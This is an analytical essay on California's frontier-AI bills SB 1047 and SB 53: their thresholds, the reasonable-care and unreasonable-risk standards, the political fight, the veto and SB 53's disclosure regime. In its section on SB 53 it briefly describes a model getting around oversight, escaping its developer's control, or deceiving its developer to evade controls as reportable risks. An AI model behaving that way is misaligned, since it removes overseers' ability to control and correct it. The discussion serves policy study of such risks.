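# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: legal standards for AI companies' safety frameworks

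## What did SB 1047 require, and how much risk did "reasonable care" allow?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. In spring 2024, when SB 1047 had its first hearings, these included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Both bills rely on the safety framework, a developer's written rules for finding, measuring and limiting the severe risks of its models.

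Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policy. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and guard their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anthropic published a full framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of an early draft, noted that the companies the bill would regulate had already promised similar safeguards. But no law required a company to have a framework, follow it, or make it adequate. SB 1047 would have required all three, while SB 53, California's current law, requires only the first two.

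The main dates:

- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduces SB 1047.
- August 2024: Wiener amends the bill, and both houses pass it.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it and commissions an expert report.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.

### What the final bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The largest models of early 2024 had used roughly a tenth as many operations, so the bill aimed at the next generation. According to the Judiciary Committee, Wiener reasoned that average performance rises predictably with training compute, while performance on any single task is harder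 to predict. Exceeding the thresholds was therefore a reason to test a model but did not show whether it was dangerous. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuners who didn't meet both thresholds had no duties, and the bill's supporters understood the original developer to remain responsible. The drafting was unclear on this point because the definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" mentioned only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million.

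SB 1047 defined "critical harms" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and a developer was not responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

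### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

The company also had to write a safety and security protocol, SB 1047's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the safeguards, the tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had kept to it. The company had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review it yearly and publish it. Redactions could protect only public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted version.

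A second set of duties applied before a developer released a model or used it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The in-house rule matters because companies use their newest models in their own research. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards.

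Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have to sign an annual statement that assessed the risk that the protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm even if the company followed it. Companies would also have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls, to the Attorney General within 72 hours if the incidents demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

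The Attorney General could sue over violations. Fines ran up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with a disaster of $500 million or more. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, and these were the larger threat.

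### Two standards in one bill

Two standards ran through these duties. The bill defined fifteen terms, one of them "person", and left both standards undefined.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill also banned developers from releasing a covered model, or using it in-house beyond the exempt purposes, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the final bill, describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", but this is circular. A more usable definition is a risk too large to justify after weighing its likelihood and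 severity against the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk.

As worded, the ban could bind a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. The neighboring duties require a developer to "take reasonable care," but the ban doesn't include that phrase. Suppose a company installs every safeguard worth its cost and finds that its model is still so good at designing pathogens that the danger outweighs the model's benefits. Under the ban, the company must keep the model off the market despite its care. A negligence lawyer might reply that holding a model back is itself a precaution, so releasing it would be careless too. The policy group Fathom describes negligence as conduct that creates or fails to avoid unreasonable risks of foreseeable harm. By that definition, the ban states explicitly what the duty of care already implied.

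The duty to take reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model when there "is" an unreasonable risk differ more sharply when a danger goes undetected. A company might test thoroughly, find nothing wrong and release a model that turns out to have been dangerous all along. It would have taken reasonable care, but whether it broke the ban would depend on whether a court considered what the company could have known or how dangerous the model actually was. On the second reading, even the most careful developer would have broken the law by releasing such a model. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide which reading was correct.

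For reasonable care the bill did give courts some guidance, in four factors that were "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether the protocol and its execution were "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the rigor with which the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks

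The comparison with other developers ties the standard to current industry practice. The factors do not include a level of risk.

### How much risk that leaves

An example with invented figures shows how the standard works. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $30 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $50 million. The safeguard costs $30 million and saves $50 million, so leaving it out is negligent. Economists write this as an inequality, after a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is negligent when

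B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of harm and L the size of the loss.

Now suppose the next safeguard would halve the risk again, to 1 in 4,000, for $40 million. It would save only $25 million in expected losses, so the developer may lawfully leave it out and accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the safeguard had cost $20 million, accepting that same risk would have been negligent. Reasonable care therefore sets no absolute limit on risk. A developer must add safeguards only while each one saves more in expected losses than it costs. If ten such models came out each year, the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 200 even if every company complied fully.

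The ban on unreasonable risk also requires weighing the remaining danger against the benefits of release, again with no fixed ceiling. An expected loss of $50 million is small beside a model worth billions to its users. By the same reasoning, such a model could pass with a 1 in 100 chance of the disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, if no affordable safeguard would reduce it. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, contrasts this standard with the one for nuclear power. He describes the nuclear rule as requiring as much safety as can reasonably be achieved, without balancing costs against benefits, and writes that reasonable care "absolutely does" balance them.

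Courts normally ask what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. The inequality is an economist's reading of that question, and courts do not usually calculate it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, trace the ordinary-prudence test to an 1837 English case about a man who ignored his neighbors' repeated warnings that his hayrick would catch fire. A jury can consider things the formula leaves out, and it might well reject a 1 in 100 chance of mass death however useful the model is. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot know in advance how much risk a jury would accept.

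### When every company is racing

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the usual starting point on whether following industry practice counts as reasonable care. Tugs without radio receivers missed weather reports of an approaching storm, and their owners argued that going without radios was reasonable because most of the industry did so. Judge Learned Hand held them negligent, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of what is feasible and expected, but the court decides what was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the systemic risks of frontier AI, similarly distinguishes "reasonable practice" from merely common practice.

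van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts generally treat a failure to meet the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Meeting those standards gives a defendant a respectable argument but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid liability. SB 1047 followed the same pattern by making the comparison with other developers' protocols relevant but not conclusive.

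This arrangement works less well when companies are racing each other. The same three authors warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. If every developer cuts its testing short, all their protocols will be "comparable". A court could still fault them all, as Hand faulted the tug owners, but Hand could point to radios that existed and that some crews already carried. In frontier AI, the missing precaution may be a technique that no company has stopped to develop, or it may be delay. The bill did not settle whether a court should count falling behind rivals as part of the burden of taking precautions. If a court should count it, racing lowers the standard of care for every developer.

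Under SB 1047, a developer was not responsible for information that people could get from sources other than covered models. It therefore could not defend itself by arguing that a rival's frontier model would have given the same answer. The bill also required the state to issue yearly guidance from 2027 on preventing unreasonable risks, which might eventually have given judges a standard other than the companies' own practices. Judges would probably have used it cautiously. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat early AI standards as evidence for experts to argue over, because the standards have arrived before the accident record that normally shapes them.

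### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Earlier drafts were stricter. The March 2024 version required developers to determine whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. A developer that could not exclude this possibility could still train the model, but only with a set of safeguards. These included a protocol that, in the wording of that spring's drafts, "provides reasonable assurance" of preventing critical harms. The Judiciary Committee still worried that the bill used "reasonable" in so many places that developers and prosecutors would struggle to interpret it.

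On August 15, 2024, Wiener's amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, Nathan Calvin gave three reasons in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*: models can behave in unexpected ways, no one can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. A misreading by critics, who claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe against every possible use, also seems to have contributed to the change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that under the old text, reasonable assurance did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

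Brookings judged that replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but made its legal standard more certain, which seems right. Under the assurance standard, a developer would have needed grounds for confidence that its protocol would work. A company that took every precaution a prudent company would take, but still could not say whether its safeguards would hold, could fail that test and yet meet the standard of reasonable care. Reasonable care has centuries of precedent and already applies to AI developers without new legislation, so what the bill added to existing law was mostly the requirements for a written protocol, publication and audits.

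The same amendments cut back pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalize a developer for inadequate precautions before a disaster. The state could now fine a developer only for a violation that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text put no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to fix or stop something, although Brookings describes the Attorney General as unable to sue at all before such harm or threat. But Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so it would have been hard to get one over a merely sloppy protocol.

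### The case for strict liability

Even before the August change, some critics thought negligence was too weak a standard for hazards of this kind. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful it was. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, reasons that because nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliably safe, a company can follow every known best practice and still cause a catastrophe. A plaintiff would then find it extremely hard to prove negligence if no one had thought of a better safeguard at the time.

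In the invented example, a developer that has bought the $30 million safeguard owes nothing under negligence if the harm still occurs, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. Under strict liability, the developer still bears that $50 million expected loss, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard that no court would have known to ask for. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where a highly significant risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training the largest models fits this description. He responds to the objection that strict liability would choke innovation by arguing that a model producing more value than harm should still be profitable after its developer has paid for the harm.

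Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest reply. If developers must pay for all the harm their models do while much of the benefit goes to other people, they may hold back models that the public would be better off having. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and he finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely for having taught the novice. Negligence is also flexible enough to cover stolen models, risky in-house use and free public releases, which liability for defective products often would not.

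The wallet example is a weaker objection to a rule limited to critical harms, which is closer to what Weil had in mind. The point about benefits still applies, because the same openly available model may help thousands of defenders and one attacker.

Neither rule works well when a disaster would cause more damage than the company is worth. If the developer in the example is worth $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $100 billion disaster costs it only $20 million in expectation. Skipping the $30 million safeguard is then cheaper under both negligence and strict liability. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, as well as punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose what might go wrong. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts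 need the power to check precautions beforehand.

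## Who supported and who opposed SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 passed the legislature by wide margins but split the AI industry. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version 41 to 16 in late August, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. The Senate then agreed to the amendments.

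The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists more than 70 academic researchers, several large unions, about 180 artists and a few AI start-ups among the supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for research that underlies modern AI, endorsed the bill. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also endorsed it, though he described the decision as "a tough call".

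Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did most of the investors who spoke up about it. Three prominent researchers also opposed it: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, formerly of Google, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Supporters argued that the companies' voluntary promises to test their models could lapse. Wiener told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Opponents mostly objected to who would enforce the rules, when, and against whom. Few argued that companies should be free to skip safety testing.

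### Should the state step in before a disaster?

The most detailed criticism came from Anthropic, which shared the bill's aims. In a letter of July 23, the company told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as written (Anthropic, 2024). That version let the state seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol failed to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody knew enough to set such standards. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own framework, and applying it to one product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". It worried that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might demand the wrong precautions.

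Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence, in which each company would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company failed to publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company whose poor protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

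Wiener's August amendments adopted much of this. They limited fines before harm occurs, dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, and required courts to consider the quality of the protocol. They kept the requirement that cloud providers check their customers' identities and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. Anthropic worried that injunctions, and audits that covered the duty of reasonable care, might bring back some of the enforcement it had opposed.

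On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It expected that companies like itself could manage the burden.

Brookings judged that the limit on lawsuits before harm occurs "significantly decreases the protective power of SB-1047". Deterrence works only on a company that takes the risk seriously. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting skeptics decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

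In its August letter, Anthropic warned that publication alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, so it wanted liability or some other hard incentive as well. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024. This was a harsher description than it had given in August, when it called SB 1047's protocols flexible and said their details were "up to" the companies.

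Some supporters thought the bill was too weak even before the August amendments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told The Markup that it was a step in the right direction but not enough. He also wanted companies to let employees take concerns anonymously to independent experts.

### Should Washington decide instead?

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter on August 21. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It said states would dilute that expertise if they competed for the few people who understand both AI and weapons. OpenAI also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California.

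Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His claim is nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving California's Attorney General and a state board responsibility for these risks, but it did not call any of the safety duties unworkable or mention reasonable care.

Several California Democrats in Congress also wanted federal rules. On August 15, eight of them, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned" but "ill-informed". After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new public reporting requirements but still thought California should defer to Congress. They noted that a state law could not stop someone from publishing a model elsewhere and making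 it available in California over the internet.

Congress had no law ready, which weakened this position. In an August 11 reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Anthropic accepted that these issues might in theory belong at the federal level but doubted that Congress would act in time.

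Some of OpenAI's staff disagreed with its management. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement of support. The signatories said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including expanded access to biological weapons. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, had already objected to the company's position in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They also disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

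Kokotajlo alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. But the bill's safety duties would not have applied, because no model had reached the compute threshold by then. The episode is better evidence for his broader point that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own procedures.

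### Was there enough evidence to legislate?

In her letter of August 7, Lofgren (2024) argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties. Meta also made the second argument. In a letter, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

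The trade group NetChoice (2024) went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own. But the bill did not depend on their doing so, since a model that helped a person build a weapon would be dangerous enough. The lack of past disasters is also weak evidence about the larger, still unbuilt models that the bill targeted.

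Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons risks from their models, and that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. On testing, he pointed to draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had issued in July. He wrote that legislators would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards.

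The August switch to a reasonable care standard only partly resolved the objection about testing. No one could say with confidence which tests would reveal a dangerous capability, so a company still could not be sure that a court would find its tests adequate.

### Start-ups, prison and leaving California

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains young companies, opposing the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out the legal case against the bill on August 2. It argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because many had raised more than that and the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year.

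A company can raise $100 million without spending that much on computing for one model. The bill's threshold for models trained from scratch was 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz also said that at least three such models, probably including GPT-4, already exceeded the threshold, but it used the figure for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25. Cheaper computing would push models below the $100 million threshold, which is why Wiener had added it, but the firm cited Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, as a reason the bill would soon reach small companies. The bill would have covered a start-up that spent more than $100 million training a very large model, as it was meant to.

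Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Drafts before August required companies to certify facts about their models under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, and Wiener (2024) replied in a July 1 letter that wrong predictions and good-faith mistakes would not count. Brookings agrees and adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. The August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

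Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument, which was that executives would have to judge which risks to list in the certificates, and their lawyers would tell them to list everything, making the documents less informative. This objection applied even after the amendments, since the final bill still required an annual statement assessing risk.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Google said the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned that even a slight migration of start-ups could hurt the state's tax revenues. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the law would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. People had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law, but the industry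 had stayed.

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not explicitly require a developer to do business in California for the law to apply. It then argued both that the bill unlawfully burdened interstate commerce and that developers could escape it by leaving the state. The second claim weakens the first. It's more plausible that some companies would have withheld particular models from Californians, as Meta had recently done with one in the European Union.

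### Open-weight models and other people's misuse

The most persistent objection concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many start-ups build on these models because they cannot afford to train their own. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open development, said they shared the bill's goals but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-development community.

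Li argued that the shutdown requirement would end open releases, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener said he had never intended to cover those copies, but the bill's text was ambiguous. In June he had limited the requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer", which included unmodified copies, but another phrase still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this, and the August amendments fixed it. Lofgren also worried that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could turn off. However, companies were already building products on models they accessed through OpenAI's servers, which OpenAI could turn off.

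Liability was harder to fix. Brookings cites evidence that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that releasing a dangerous model's weights was itself negligent. Brookings argues that this may already be true under existing law, in which case the bill would have changed little. But the bill gave the Attorney General a specific power to sue and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, so a cautious company would probably have published less.

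Discouraging open releases could have done harm or good, depending on the model. Ng told KQED that fewer open releases would make AI less safe, because outside researchers would find fewer problems. That's a serious loss for most models, but the bill was meant to discourage the release of models that could help a novice cause mass casualties. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, even though Newsom had vetoed the bill.

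Ng also thought the law should punish harmful uses and not regulate the technology. The best answer to this is in Anthropic's July letter. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame, because it had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. Laws against terrorism also do little to deter an attacker who expects to die, so it makes sense to put some of the duty on the company that can prevent its model from helping.

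In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies were still telling Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The final text demanded no guarantee. The claim about liability was wrong about the duty of reasonable care, and was accurate about the ban on dangerous releases only under the strictest reading of that ban.

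### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but in his veto message he rejected some of the opponents' main arguments (Newsom, 2024). He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover and to the evidence it was based on.

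Newsom first objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill would indeed have missed a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, even if the state had later lowered the compute threshold. The $100 million floor that caused this gap was there to protect start-ups. Removing it would have answered Newsom's objection, but it would also have confirmed many investors' fears that the bill would burden start-ups.

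Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Regulating by setting makes sense for harms such as biased hiring, but it works less well for the harms SB 1047 covered, because the same general-purpose model can help one user with homework and another with a pathogen. Someone who steals the weights can also use a model that the developer never deployed. How a company releases a model does affect the risk, but the bill's reasonable care standard already allowed for that, because a company that monitors its users can justify different safeguards from one that publishes its weights.

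Newsom's third objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not say what such an analysis would have to show, or which part of the bill the existing evidence failed to support. The bill would have produced evidence by requiring detailed test records, audits and incident reports. Newsom instead convened a group of experts to study the question.

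Wiener responded the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. He described Newsom's argument in the veto message as being "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while the bill could still be changed. His criticism that Newsom's argument was inconsistent is mostly fair. One can consistently want a law to cover dangerous small models and spare harmless uses of large ones, but Newsom offered no test for telling them apart. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren approved of the veto and said the issue belonged at the federal level, a view Newsom had declined to endorse.

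In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the bill's reasonable care standard, its ban on unreasonable risk, or the liability that had worried investors. He came closest when he criticized its "stringent standards," but he objected to which uses they applied to, not how much care they required. He wanted companies to adopt safety protocols, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable. A legislator drafting the next bill could not tell from the message how much safety he would let the law require.

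## How did the expert report and SB 53 change the legal standard?

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on unreasonable risk. Instead, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The expert report he commissioned, published between the veto and the signing, recommended disclosure and outside checks but did not propose a level of safety.

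### The California Report

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for lawmakers but did not argue for or against any bill.

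Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The report takes a broad view of what counts as evidence, including simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. This weakens the argument that lawmakers should ignore the risk of AI catastrophes because none has occurred. Direct evidence had also grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

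Two of the report's historical cases concern companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies played up the uncertainty in public. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of this. They conclude that the public needs information from developers, who know the most about their models, but that someone independent should check it, an approach they call "trust but verify".

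The early internet shows why security problems should be addressed early. Researchers had warned about weak security for years before 1988, when the Morris worm, a student's program, infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained after the attack because so much already depended on the network's original design.

The report also describes three successes: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. All three involve rules about safety itself. Building codes, for example, set a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches rather than requiring builders to publish their own stair policies and follow them. Disclosure was less effective in the tobacco case, where Congress required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs and, according to the report, missed the chance to reduce smoking further. This history supports a stronger law than the report recommends,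 but building codes developed through long trial and error, and frontier AI has no comparable record.

The recommendations cover five areas:

- **Disclosure.** Developers should publish more about their training data, safety practices, security and testing. An index of 14 major developers gave them an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.
- **Outside assessment.** Independent researchers need legal protection, because companies' terms of service often let them ban people who look for safety flaws.
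- **Whistleblowers.** Lawmakers should consider protecting people who report a serious risk even if the company has broken no law.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report a narrow set of harms, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- **Thresholds.** Training compute works best as a first filter, and company size is usually a poor test, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models.

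The report does not propose a standard of care or a level of acceptable risk. It says disclosure can help show whether further policy is needed "to lower risk to acceptable levels", but not what those levels are. It comes closest when it advises focusing on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds beyond earlier technologies such as search engines. This helps separate new dangers from old ones, but it doesn't set a limit on new danger. The baseline is also earlier technology rather than a rival's AI model, a difference that matters under SB 53.

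### SB 53's requirements

As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) warned that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below the compute threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

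A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, SB 53's name for a safety framework. The document has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of outside evaluators
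- its security for unreleased model weights
- its handling of risks from in-house use, including a model getting around oversight
- its use of national and international standards and industry best practices

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Finding such a risk doesn't bar a company from releasing the model. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers must say "whether and how" they manage these risks but don't have to meet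 any particular standard.

The company must then follow the framework it wrote. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need the state's approval, and a company may justify weakening its safeguards by pointing to competition. A company could also change its framework, release a model under the new version the next day, and publish the change weeks later. It is unclear whether the old, published version would still bind the company in the meantime.

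A large developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

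All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights count only if the theft results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a company's most dangerous model without the company having to report it. A model deceiving its developer counts even without any injury, but only if it does so to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

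Companies may not retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation. That law helps them less if their company is following a bad framework, because there may be no violation to report.

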